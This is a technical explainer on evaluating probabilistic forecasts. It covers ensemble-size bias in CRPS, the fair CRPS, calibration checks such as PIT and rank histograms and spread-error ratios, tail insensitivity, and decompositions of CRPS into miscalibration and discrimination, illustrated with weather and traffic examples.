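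In tests on traffic data, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) computed CRPS from only eight samples in *Towards Unifying Diffusion Models for Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Graph Learning*, and Wen, Lin and colleagues averaged eight for their point forecasts in *DiffSTG*. Wen, Lin and colleagues judged five or ten samples enough and found little improvement beyond 32. By the $1/M$ rule, going from 8 to 32 would cut the inflation in CRPS from 12.5% to 3%. If every model in a test draws eight samples, the inflation is similar for all of them, but their scores can't be compared with scores from 100 samples in another paper.

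### The fair CRPS

Ferro's fair estimator, published in 2014, removes the bias by leaving out the pairs that match a member with itself:

$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{fair}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j<k}|x_j-x_k| .$$

For the earlier ensemble of 48, 54 and 63 mph with an outcome of 57 mph, the usual CRPS was 2.67 mph. The sum in the fair version counts each pair of members once, which gives $6-30/6=1$ mph. The difference is large because the ensemble has only three members.

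The correction removes the bias but not the noise. In simulations by Zamo and Naveau, fair scores for a single outcome still varied considerably between random ensembles, even with 100 members. Averaging the scores over many forecasts gave accurate results even for small ensembles.

RMSE has a similar correction. *Sonny-ENS* (2026), a machine-learning weather ensemble, reports the fair CRPS together with the corrected RMSE, $\sqrt{\text{MSE}-\text{Var}/M}$, where MSE is the mean squared error of the ensemble mean and Var is the ensemble variance. The spread-error ratio also needs a correction. If the variance calculation divides by $M$, a perfectly calibrated eight-member ensemble has a ratio of 0.88. Roberts multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{(M+1)/(M-1)}$, which raises it to 1.

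The fair CRPS has a weakness as a training objective. If every member but one equals the outcome, the remaining member can take any value without raising the score above zero. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, trained an ECMWF weather model with low-precision arithmetic, which makes such ties more likely. They instead used an "almost fair" score, a weighted average of 95% fair CRPS and 5% usual CRPS. Their training ensembles had only four members, or two in the high-resolution version. With two members and normal forecasts, the almost fair score is lowest at 95% of the right spread, and the usual score is lowest at 38%.

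The fair estimator also requires independent members. Roberts examined a correction method that ties every member to the ensemble mean, and tuned it to minimise the fair CRPS. The tuning made an already reliable ensemble too wide, which improved the fair CRPS but made the forecast worse. According to Roberts's formulas, the members' distances from the mean grow by a factor of about 2.4 with three members and 1.3 with nine when most of the variation in outcomes is predictable.

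Some weather model developers deliberately keep the usual formula for related reasons. *GenCast* (2023) starts its forecasts from a limited set of existing weather analyses and would have to reuse them to produce a larger ensemble. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) combines several separately trained networks, so its ensemble members are not independent draws. Its developers also want to score the forecasts that users would receive. Zamo and Naveau recommend the usual formula for that purpose, and the fair one for estimating how good an infinitely large ensemble would be.

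A comparison between two ensembles can be unfair even when they have the same number of members. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) compares random sets of four members from a 90-member ensemble with a four-member physical model, but notes that the remaining bias depends on spread. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) reduces 200 members to ten quantiles before comparing them with a ten-member ensemble. For a calibrated normal forecast, using ten random members raises CRPS by 10%, but using ten well-placed quantiles raises it by less than 1%, so the reduced ensemble keeps most of the advantage of having 200 members.

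### Pooling sites and rescaling scores

The choice of average can reverse a ranking even when both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Suppose that a network has nine quiet sensors and one busy one, and that forecasters C and D have normal errors with these standard deviations:

| | Each quiet sensor | Busy sensor | RMSE over all readings | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.2 | 9 | 3.07 | 1.12 |
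| D | 1.0 | 10 | 3.30 | 1.07 |

C has the lower RMSE and D has the lower CRPS. The busy sensor accounts for 92% of D's squared error but only 53% of its CRPS. If the analyst instead calculated an RMSE for each sensor and averaged the ten values, D would have the lower RMSE too (1.90 against 1.98).

The same problem arises when a paper pools variables with different units or households of different sizes. In Erbil, median daily use ranged from about 7 kWh in one house to 36 kWh in another, so Neupane divided each house's MAE and CRPS by a measure of that house's past variability. *LiveHouse-TS* standardises each series before computing RMSE.

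Dividing every model's score on a series by the same number keeps their order on that series but can change their order on an average over several series. Suppose two sites have average flows of 100 and 10 vehicles. Model P has a CRPS of 10 at the large site and 2 at the small one, and model Q has 11 and 1.5. P has the better plain average (6 against 6.25). If each score is first divided by its site's average flow, Q has the better average (0.13 against 0.15).

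Papers often call a rescaled version of the score CRPS. *Zeus* (2026) divides quantile losses by the sum of the absolute outcomes, and then by the score of a simple seasonal forecast. Dividing by the size of the outcomes is a poor choice for temperatures in degrees Celsius, because the divisor is tiny near freezing and switching to kelvin would sharply lower the score without changing the forecasts.

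*DiffSTG* reports a CRPS of 0.06 and an MAE of 17.68 vehicles for its new model on one traffic dataset. A calibrated normal forecast with that MAE would have a CRPS of about 12.5, so the published CRPS must be on a different scale, although the paper's formula shows no divisor. The paper also reports a 14.3% improvement in CRPS on that dataset, from 0.07 to 0.06, but because those scores are rounded, the actual improvement could be anywhere from almost nothing to 27%.

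### Coarse quantiles and summed series

Neupane approximates CRPS by averaging pinball losses at nine levels, from 10% to 90%, and doubling the average. For a calibrated normal forecast, the result is about 9% too high, because the missing levels near 0% and 100% have the smallest losses. Neupane describes it instead as slightly too low, by the same amount for every model. For a forecast with no spread, the approximation is exact. That forecast's true CRPS is 41% higher than the calibrated forecast's, but its nine-level score is only 29% higher. A coarse grid can therefore understate the penalty for overconfidence.

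*Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model* (2025) compared a quantile-based score with the full CRPS on real forecasts, by fitting full distributions to the quantiles that teams submitted to a US influenza contest. The two scores had a correlation near 0.9 at each lead time, so the quantile-based score was a good but imperfect substitute for the full CRPS.

A finer grid of quantiles does not correct an error in the CRPS formula. *On the Importance of Clearsky Model in Short-Term Solar Radiation Forecasting* (2025) uses 101 quantiles, but its printed formula averages their absolute distances from the outcome and omits the term that subtracts for the distances between quantiles. Under that formula, a calibrated normal forecast would score 41% worse than a forecast that gave its median with certainty.

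Some papers on many related series report the CRPS of their sum. If a traffic forecast is 10 vehicles too high at one sensor and 10 too low at another, the errors cancel in the sum but still count in an RMSE calculated sensor by sensor.

### Checks for a results table

- See which number the RMSE uses. For skewed outcomes, a model scored on its median is at a disadvantage against one scored on its mean.
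- Find the number of members and the CRPS formula. With eight members and the usual formula, a CRPS gap of 10% between an ensemble and an exact distribution may be due to sampling alone.
- Divide RMSE by MAE. A ratio well above 1.25 suggests large misses, or a mixture of easy and hard cases.
- Divide CRPS by MAE. A calibrated normal forecast gives about 0.71. Above 1, the model would have scored better by issuing only its point forecast, and a value close to zero usually means that the paper has rescaled its CRPS.
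- Look for separate results by site, variable and lead time, and check whether the ranking holds in most of them.
- Check the quantile levels, the divisor and whether the paper summed the series before scoring.
- Compare the gap between models with the rounding of the published figures.

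## Calibration and sharpness

The checks so far need only a table of published scores. Anyone who has the forecasts and outcomes can test calibration and sharpness directly and find out whether a wrong spread is causing a poor CRPS. But each common test misses some faults, and some bad forecasts pass several of them.

### The sharpness principle

Gneiting and colleagues proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Among calibrated forecasts, the narrowest are the most useful.

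They illustrated this with a simple simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a signal, which a well-informed forecaster can see, and noise, which nobody can predict. Both are standard normal. The ideal forecast is a normal distribution centred on the signal with variance 1. A climatological forecaster ignores the signal and issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. The table adds a forecaster who forecasts the signal's value with certainty and two who know the signal but state the wrong spread.

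| Forecast | RMSE | Width of 80% interval | Outcomes inside it | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: signal, spread 1 | 1.00 | 2.56 | 80% | 0.564 |
| Climatology | 1.41 | 3.62 | 80% | 0.798 |
| Signal, for certain | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | 0.798 |
| Signal, spread 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 48% | 0.610 |
| Signal, spread 2 | 1.00 | 5.13 | 99% | 0.656 |

Climatology and the point forecast have the same CRPS. Climatology has the right spread for its errors, so its CRPS is its RMSE divided by $\sqrt\pi$, or $\sqrt2/\sqrt\pi$. The CRPS of the point forecast is its mean absolute error, which is also $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Climatology is calibrated but not sharp, whereas the point forecast is as sharp as possible because it includes no uncertainty. The point forecast has the same RMSE as the ideal forecast.

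The tie occurs only when the signal and the noise have equal variance. If the signal has variance $a^2$, the CRPS of climatology becomes $\sqrt{(1+a^2)/\pi}$, while the CRPS of the point forecast stays the same. So a point forecast at the signal has a lower CRPS than climatology only when the signal explains more than half of the variance in outcomes, although it has a lower RMSE however weak the signal is.

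The ideal forecast is as calibrated and sharp as the available information allows. Better information improves sharpness without reducing calibration. If half of the noise variance became predictable, the ideal forecaster could cut the spread from 1 to 0.71 and stay calibrated, and CRPS would fall to 0.399. Calibration and sharpness trade off when a forecaster changes the stated spread without learning anything new. Narrowing it from 1 to 0.5 halves the width of the intervals, but they then contain only 48% of outcomes. An overconfident forecaster can improve calibration by widening the spread, which makes the forecast less sharp.

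Calibration and average width together do not determine the CRPS. The forecast in the last row is wider than climatology and much worse calibrated, yet its CRPS is 18% lower, because its mean follows the signal. In *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, Leutbecher calls this ability to sort outcomes into distinct groups "resolution". A decomposition of CRPS can measure it separately.

### Coverage and width of intervals

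The simplest calibration check is to measure coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. A central 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, and its coverage should be close to 80%. Coverage means little without the average interval width, since a forecaster can raise coverage by stating wider intervals.

Neupane's tests of household electricity forecasts show why both coverage and interval width are needed. Over the first week, the 80% intervals of Chronos-2, a model pretrained on other time series, and XGBoost, a tree-based model, had the same average width, 16.7 kWh, but Chronos-2's covered 78% of outcomes and XGBoost's covered 74%. XGBoost's MAE was only 2% higher, but its scaled CRPS was 7% higher. One plausible reason is that XGBoost's interval widths were based on past errors for each house and lead time and stayed fixed for four weeks,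 so they could not widen on an unusually uncertain day. The rule that repeats the last day's use covered 96% of outcomes, but its intervals were 42.6 kWh wide.

Coverage at a single level can be right by accident. Gneiting and colleagues examined 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre in the north-western United States. A standard time-series model issued normal distributions. Their 90% intervals covered 90.4% of outcomes, but their 50% intervals covered 55.6%, so the distributions were too wide in the middle. Normal distributions tend to have this problem when most errors are small and a few are very large.

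Checking interval coverage can also miss a bias. In the signal-plus-noise example, suppose a forecaster's mean is always too low by 1 and the stated spread is 1.44. The 80% intervals cover 80% of outcomes, but almost all the misses fall above the interval. CRPS is 0.81, which is 43% higher than for the ideal forecast. Counting the misses on each side separately would reveal the bias.

Small differences in coverage may be due to chance. With 100 independent cases, the observed coverage of a perfectly calibrated 80% interval has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Forecast errors tend to be correlated across neighbouring sensors and consecutive hours, so thousands of traffic readings may amount to far fewer independent cases.

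### Histograms of where outcomes fall

The probability integral transform (PIT) checks calibration at all probability levels together. It is the forecast probability of a value no higher than the outcome, $F(y)$. If a traffic speed equals the 30% quantile of its forecast, the PIT value is 0.3. When forecasts are calibrated, 10% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, 20% below the 20% quantile and so on, so a histogram of many PIT values is flat.

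The equivalent for an ensemble is the rank histogram. The $M$ members divide the possible values into $M+1$ slots, and the analyst counts how often the outcome lands in each. For the earlier ensemble of 48, 54 and 63 mph, an outcome of 57 mph lands in the third of four slots. If the outcome behaves like one more member, every slot is equally likely. The outcome therefore falls outside the range of even a perfect ensemble with probability $2/(M+1)$, which is half the time with three members and 4% of the time with 50.

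The usual readings of the four common shapes are below, with examples from the signal-plus-noise case.

| Shape | Usual reading | Example | Outcomes in lowest tenth | Outcomes in highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Calibrated | Signal, spread 1 | 10% | 10% |
| U-shaped | Too narrow | Signal, spread 0.5 | 26% | 26% |
| Humped | Too wide | Signal, spread 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Rising to the right | Mean too low | Signal minus 0.5, spread 1 | 4% | 22% |

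A slope in the other direction suggests that the mean is too high.

A U-shaped histogram can come from biases that change sign as well as from a spread that is too narrow. Gneiting and colleagues describe a forecaster who states the right spread but whose mean is too high by 1 half the time and too low by 1 the rest. A traffic model that is too optimistic in the rush hour and too pessimistic at night would behave similarly. About 20% of outcomes then land in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution and 20% in the highest, so the forecaster looks overconfident. Widening the spread from 1 to 1.41 would bring each of those figures close to 10%, but it would lower CRPS by only 3%, from 0.835 to 0.808. Removing the biases would lower it by 32%, to 0.564. Separate histograms for rush hour and night would slope in opposite directions, showing that the biases should be corrected instead of the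 spread.

### The spread-error ratio

The spread-error ratio condenses the comparison into one number, but small ensembles need a correction, because sampling noise raises the RMSE of the ensemble mean. Rozet, Ohana and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Latent Space*, use a result that Fortin and colleagues published in 2014:

$$\text{RMSE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\times\text{spread}.$$

If the variance calculation divides by $M-1$, multiplying the raw ratio by that square root corrects it. If it divides by $M$, the correct factor is Roberts's larger one. Leutbecher considers the correction negligible for most purposes with about 50 members, but necessary with 20 or fewer.

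Lima, Koukoula and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, needed Roberts's factor to compare a three-member physics-based model with a 50-member generative model. They multiplied the physics-based model's ratio by 1.41 and the generative model's ratio by 1.02.

But the correction assumes that the members are random draws. Lima and colleagues ran the physics-based model with only the driest, the middle and the wettest of the 50 available forecasts, because each run takes a lot of computing. For a single normally distributed quantity, choosing members this way from a perfect 50-member ensemble would give a ratio of about 2.6 after the correction. The distortion at any one location is probably smaller, because they ranked the forecasts by average rainfall over the whole region, but the physics-based model's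 ratio is still hard to interpret.

Bias and observation error both lower the ratio of spread to error because they increase the measured error. If a forecast's spread matches its random errors but it also has a constant bias of the same size, the ratio is 0.71, even though the spread would need no change once the bias was removed. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, describe the usual correction for observation error, which is to subtract its variance from the mean squared error before calculating the ratio.

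Some papers use the name "spread-skill ratio" for a different quantity. Yang, Briant and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles*, divide the average absolute difference between two members by the average absolute difference between a member and the outcome. For normal forecasts with errors of standard deviation $s$ and stated spread $\sigma$, this ratio is

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}} .$$

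It also equals 1 when the spread is right, but elsewhere it differs from the standard ratio:

| Standard ratio $\sigma/s$ | Ratio from absolute differences |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.26 |
| Very large | at most 1.41 |

Here a value of 1.26 means that the spread is twice what it should be, whereas on the standard scale it would be a moderate excess. One advantage of the version based on absolute differences is that it needs no correction for ensemble size if the calculation leaves out the same pairs as the fair CRPS.

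Yang and colleagues used the ratio to compare a new method of training fast, one-step copies of the weather model GenCast with two existing methods. The existing methods gave competitive ensemble means at short lead times, but their CRPS worsened faster than the new method's. Their low ratios suggested that their ensembles had too little spread.

### Wrong forecasts that pass the checks

In 2001 Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that unreliable ensembles can produce a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues turned the warning into a forecaster they named after Hamill. On each occasion this forecaster picks one of three forecasts at random, and none of them is right:

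| Forecast | Outcomes in its lowest tenth |
|---|---|
| Signal plus 0.5, spread 1 | 21.7% |
| Signal minus 0.5, spread 1 | 3.7% |
| Signal, spread 1.3 | 4.8% |
| Average of the three | 10.1% |

The two biased forecasts have PIT histograms that slope in opposite directions and add up to a U shape. The wide forecast has a hump-shaped histogram that cancels the U almost exactly. Gneiting and colleagues show that the cumulative distribution of PIT values differs from that of a perfectly calibrated forecaster by at most 0.0032, too little for any test of ordinary size to detect. In 10,000 simulated forecasts, the 50% intervals covered 50.9% of outcomes and the 90% intervals covered 89.5%. The spread-error ratio is 1.03, so it doesn't reveal a problem either.

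Both scores reflect the fault: Hamill's forecaster has an expected RMSE of 1.08 and a CRPS of 0.614, which are 8% and 9% higher than the ideal forecaster's. Its intervals are also 10% wider on average. In practice, however, the ideal forecaster's scores are unknown, and the analyst can detect the errors only by separating the three kinds of forecast, for example by season or weather type.

A PIT histogram can be flat even when the forecasts are too sharp. Gneiting and colleagues give a construction in which two kinds of day alternate. Suppose the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 on volatile days and 0.25 on calm days. A forecaster following this construction could issue suitably shaped distributions with standard deviations of 0.79 on volatile days and 0.40 on calm days. The excess width on calm days offsets the overconfidence on volatile days, so the pooled PIT histogram is exactly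 flat, yet the average variance is 26% lower than the ideal forecaster's. Someone who chose the sharpest forecast among those with flat histograms would therefore prefer this one to the ideal forecast.

For this reason Gneiting and colleagues call the sharpness principle a conjecture. They suggest that it may hold if calibration is defined strictly enough, such as calibration within many subsets of the cases, but they prove only a limited version, for forecasters who issue the same distribution every time. The true distribution would still have the best expected score under a strictly proper score such as CRPS.

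Dirkson and Buehner found a more practical failure when they simulated 100,000 forecasts from a 50-member ensemble. The members varied too much over time, with a long-run variance of 4 compared with 1 for the outcomes. Such a model would forecast a heatwave when the weather was going to be warm, and a severe frost when it was going to be cool. The spread still matched the error of the ensemble mean, and the rank histogram was flat. Yet whenever the ensemble predicted something far from normal, the outcome tended to lie among the members closest to normal.

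Both checks miss the problem here because they pool the gaps between forecasts and outcomes without testing whether those gaps depend on the forecast. The dependence was very strong in this simulation. The covariances Dirkson and Buehner chose imply that multiplying the ensemble mean by 0.54 would cut its RMSE from 0.84 to 0.15, but neither check would have given a forecaster a reason to change anything. Dirkson and Buehner warn that tuning an ensemble until its spread matches its error can make the forecasts worse, and they argue that the same pattern is plausible in operational weather ensembles.

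They propose three comparisons at each location and lead time. The members and the outcomes should have the same long-run mean and the same long-run variance, and two members should correlate with each other as strongly as a member does with the outcome. In the simulation, comparing the variances would have revealed the fault immediately. The method assumes that any mismatch stays constant over the test period, and it checks only means, variances and correlations. Climatology would pass all three comparisons, so a score is still needed to tell a useful forecast from one that is merely calibrated.

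### Weak sensitivity to the tails

CRPS has a blind spot of its own, because extreme quantiles contribute very little to it. As CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels, it is possible to work out how much each range of levels contributes. For a calibrated normal forecast the shares are:

| Quantile levels | Share of all levels | Share of CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% and above 90% | 20% | 7% |
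| Below 5% and above 95% | 10% | 2% |
| Below 1% and above 99% | 2% | 0.1% |

Suppose a forecaster issues the correct normal distribution, except that all the probability more than two standard deviations from the mean is moved to the two points exactly two standard deviations away. Almost one outcome in 20 will then fall where the forecast gave zero probability. The expected CRPS rises by less than 0.04%, far too little to notice in a real test, and the 50%, 80% and 90% intervals do not change. The error would show in the supposed 99% interval, which would cover only 95% of outcomes, and in the logarithmic score, which would be infinite.

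de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, met the same problem with forecasts of French national electricity load. Their basic model issued normal distributions whose spread responded only in a limited way to conditions. A correction then let the spread depend on temperature, cloud cover, holidays and the time of year. It did not alter the mean forecast, so RMSE stayed the same. CRPS improved by just 1.2%, from 285 to 281 MW after rounding, but the pinball loss improved by 14% at the 1% quantile and 11% at the 99% quantile. De Vilmarest and colleagues name this under-representation of extreme quantiles as the main drawback of CRPS.

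They then combined load forecasts based on three weather forecasts, and also used the disagreement between them to help estimate the spread. This reduced the loss by 21% at the 1% quantile and 17% at the 99% quantile, compared with the basic model running on a single weather forecast. The differences in CRPS between the methods were again small.

For a grid operator deciding how much reserve power to hold, the extreme quantiles may matter more than the rest of the distribution, so it makes sense to report their losses alongside CRPS. Estimating those losses requires a long test period, because in a year of hourly data only about 88 outcomes should fall below the 1% quantile, and many of them may belong to the same few days.

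## Splitting CRPS into miscalibration and discrimination

A high CRPS can mean that a forecaster states the wrong probabilities, as forecaster A does, or that the forecaster has little idea which days will differ from the average. To find out how much each problem contributes, an analyst can compare three mean scores over the same cases: the score of the original forecasts, the score of a recalibrated version, and the score of climatology, here the distribution of all outcomes in the test. Then

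$$\text{CRPS}=\underbrace{(\text{CRPS}-\text{CRPS}_{\text{cal}})}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{(\text{CRPS}_{\text{clim}}-\text{CRPS}_{\text{cal}})}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\text{CRPS}_{\text{clim}}}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

Miscalibration is how much recalibration would improve the CRPS. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than climatology. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every forecaster in the test. The equation always holds because the extra terms cancel, but choosing how to recalibrate is difficult.

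### The split for yes/no forecasts

Murphy introduced this kind of split in 1973 for the Brier score of yes/no forecasts. These forecasts are easy to recalibrate because the analyst can group cases by their stated probability and replace each probability with the event's observed frequency in that group.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of a traffic jam on 50 days and a 10% chance on another 50. Jams occur on 35 of the first 50 days and on 15 of the other 50.

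| Forecast | Chance on the first 50 days | Chance on the other 50 | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Recalibrated | 70% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Climatology | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Miscalibration and discrimination are both 0.04, so they cancel, and the forecaster scores no better than climatology. The forecasts still separate the two kinds of day quite well, so replacing 90% with 70% and 10% with 30% would make them score better than climatology.

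### Earlier splits of CRPS and their defects

Candille and Talagrand (2005) extended Murphy's method to CRPS, where each forecast is a whole distribution, by grouping cases with identical predictive distributions and replacing each forecast with the distribution of outcomes in its group. But in practice hardly any two forecasts are identical. When each case forms its own group, the "recalibrated" forecast gives 100% probability to whatever happened and its CRPS is zero, so the method counts the entire CRPS as miscalibration, however good the forecasts are. Grouping similar forecasts would avoid this, but the result would depend on the choice of groups.

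Hersbach's 2000 method is designed for ensembles. For each gap between neighbouring members, it compares the share of members below the gap with the frequency of outcomes below it, giving wide gaps more weight. The weighted squared differences add up to the miscalibration, and discrimination is the remainder. This remainder can be negative, which makes no sense for a measure of information. Arnold and colleagues give an example, restated here in traffic speeds. An ensemble issues 54 and 66 mph on both of two days, and the observed speeds are 58 and 62 mph. The ensemble's CRPS is 3 mph and climatology's is 1 mph. A forecast that never changes has no discrimination, so miscalibration should be 2 mph. Hersbach's original method instead gives a miscalibration of 0 and a discrimination of −2 mph.

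Hersbach's components are also awkward to combine. The CRPS of two regions together is the weighted average of their separate scores, but Leutbecher (2016) points out in *Ensemble Verification II* that the components do not average in this way.

Other researchers have split the Brier score at each threshold, or the pinball loss at each quantile level, and added up the results. These methods never give negative components, but they recalibrate each threshold or level separately, so the recalibrated values may be inconsistent. For example, the recalibrated chance of a speed below 50 mph could be higher than the chance of a speed below 60 mph.

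### Isotonic distributional regression

Arnold and colleagues recalibrate with isotonic distributional regression, a method that Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting published in 2021. It assumes only that a higher forecast never leads to a lower recalibrated distribution. It finds the set of distributions with the lowest mean CRPS among all sets that meet this condition.

It is easiest to follow with single-valued forecasts. Here are four, sorted from low to high:

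| Forecast (mph) | Outcome (mph) | Recalibrated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 35 for certain |
| 40 | 50 | 45 or 50, 50% each |
| 50 | 45 | 45 or 50, 50% each |
| 60 | 62 | 62 for certain |

For a threshold of 45 mph, an outcome counts as 1 if it is at or below the threshold and 0 if it is above. Going down the table, this gives the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, with the third outcome exactly at the threshold. The probability of a speed at or below 45 mph should not rise as the forecast rises, but the sequence rises from 0 to 1 between the second and third cases. The method averages those two values, giving 1, ½, ½, 0. Repeating this for every threshold produces the distributions in the last column.

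The original forecasts have a CRPS of 5.5 mph, the recalibrated ones 0.6 mph and climatology 5.4 mph. Miscalibration is therefore 4.9 mph (5.5 − 0.6) and discrimination 4.8 mph (5.4 − 0.6). Both are far too high, because recalibration with only four cases fits the outcomes almost exactly. A meaningful result requires hundreds of cases.

Neither component can be negative, because the method minimizes CRPS over all forecasts that obey the ordering rule, including the original forecasts and climatology.

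When the forecasts are distributions, one counts as higher than another only if it gives at least as high a probability of exceeding every threshold. Two normal distributions with different spreads can't be ordered this way, because the wider one has more probability in both tails. If most pairs can't be ordered, the method has little to average and runs into the same problem as Candille and Talagrand's. Arnold and colleagues solve this by cutting the distributions off outside a range that contains all the outcomes, so that it no longer matters if the distribution functions cross far out in the tails. They choose the range so that the mean CRPS changes by less than a thousandth.

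The method is slow on large test sets because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of cases. Arnold and colleagues still consider a slightly modified version of Hersbach's method workable for very large sets of ensemble forecasts.

### Rain at Frankfurt

The choice of method makes a large difference in practice. One of Arnold and colleagues' case studies covers ECMWF's 52-member ensemble forecasts of daily rainfall at Frankfurt Airport in 2015 and 2016. One day ahead, the mean CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty was 1.21 mm.

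| Method | Miscalibration (mm) | Discrimination (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Candille and Talagrand | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| Isotonic distributional regression | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Separate quantile levels | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Separate thresholds | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Hersbach, modified | 0.08 | 0.54 |

According to the isotonic method, recalibration could lower the CRPS by 45%, to 0.41 mm, compared with only 11% according to Hersbach's method. The isotonic figure is probably somewhat too high, because the regression was fitted and scored on the same outcomes. But correction methods trained on data from 2007 to 2014 also improved the CRPS considerably, so much of the miscalibration was real. Among those methods, the ones that assumed a fixed shape for the distribution discriminated better, while the more flexible ones were better calibrated.

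### Which reversals recalibration can undo

Forecaster A had a lower RMSE than forecaster B but a higher CRPS. To split their scores, we assume the outcomes have a long-run standard deviation of 2 and each forecaster's errors are unrelated to the forecasts. The uncertainty term is then 1.128 for every forecaster. The table adds forecaster E, whose errors are much larger but who states the right spread.

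| Forecaster | RMSE | Stated spread | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.681 | 0.117 | 0.564 |
| A, spread corrected | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.564 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.621 | 0 | 0.508 |
| E | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.016 | 0 | 0.113 |

A's discrimination is better than B's by 0.056, but miscalibration adds 0.117 to A's CRPS. The reversal therefore comes entirely from miscalibration, and multiplying A's spread by four would remove it.

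Correcting A's spread would require estimating that factor from past errors, but the estimate need not be very accurate. With 50 independent errors, the estimated spread would typically be within about 10% of the right value, which is close enough for A to still score much better than B.

Recalibration cannot help E, who is perfectly calibrated but has a CRPS only 10% lower than climatology's, because it works from the forecasts alone and cannot add information that they lack. E may have poor data, or a model that makes poor use of good data, and the discrimination score would be the same in both cases. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) separates the two by adding a term for information that was in the inputs but lost in making the forecast. Estimating that term requires an estimate of how good a forecast the inputs allow, which could come from a better model trained on the same data.

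Recalibration can also improve RMSE if the mean forecast is miscalibrated. In Dirkson and Buehner's simulated ensemble, shrinking the mean by a constant factor removed most of the error. This correction preserves the order of the forecasts, so isotonic regression on the ensemble mean would recover it.

### Potential CRPS

Miscalibration also complicates comparisons between models that issue single-valued forecasts. Many AI weather models learn by minimising squared error, so a comparison on RMSE may favour them over physics-based models, which have no such target. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes recalibrating every model in the same way before scoring it. (AIWP is AI-based weather prediction, and NWP is numerical, or physics-based, weather prediction.) The method turns each model's forecasts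 into distributions with isotonic distributional regression, then takes their mean CRPS. This "potential CRPS" equals uncertainty minus discrimination, so the model's own miscalibration does not affect it.

They illustrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes that depend on a weather state, a number between 0 and 10. Four models know the state exactly but report different things:

| Number reported | RMSE | MAE | Potential CRPS |
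|---|---|---|---|
| The weather state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 3.52 |
| Mean outcome for that state | 7.58 | 5.09 | 3.52 |
| Median outcome | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 3.52 |

The highest RMSE is 64% above the lowest, although all four models' forecasts contain the same information. The forecasts from each model are in the same order from lowest to highest. Isotonic regression uses only this order, so it gives all four models the same distributions and the same score.

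Gneiting and colleagues then applied the measure to WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark of global weather forecasts for 2020. They compared two AI models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, on surface pressure, temperature and wind speed one to ten days ahead. GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS for every variable and lead time when all three models started from ECMWF's own analysis and were scored against it. Its advantage therefore doesn't come only from training on squared error. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind but did worse on temperature.

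The starting data also affected the results. AI models started from a different analysis, ERA5, kept their general ranking against HRES on pressure and wind, but their ranking on temperature depended on which analysis was used as the truth.

### Recalibrating on the test data

One objection to potential CRPS is that its regression is fitted to the same outcomes it is scored on, which no real forecaster could do. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) applies an isotonic split of the Brier score to AI models' judgements of whether a question can be answered. It treats the fit as a description of the test data and warns that it can be optimistic in small samples.

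Gneiting and colleagues accept that this makes potential CRPS slightly optimistic, but argue that it is also pessimistic because a real probabilistic forecasting system has more information than a single number. They hoped the two effects would roughly balance, so they compared the potential CRPS of HRES with the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble. The two scores were very close across the globe, and closer than in an earlier comparison that used lagged ensembles, which combine forecasts issued at different times. Potential CRPS was somewhat too low one day ahead and too high at seven and ten days.

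This reply supports using potential CRPS as a rough guide to the score of a good ensemble, but the balance is partly luck and changes with lead time. A more direct answer is to fit the regression on some years and score it on others. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, did this for rainfall over Africa, holding out two years at a time between 2020 and 2025. Miscalibration can then be slightly negative, because a correction learned from other years may make a forecast worse.

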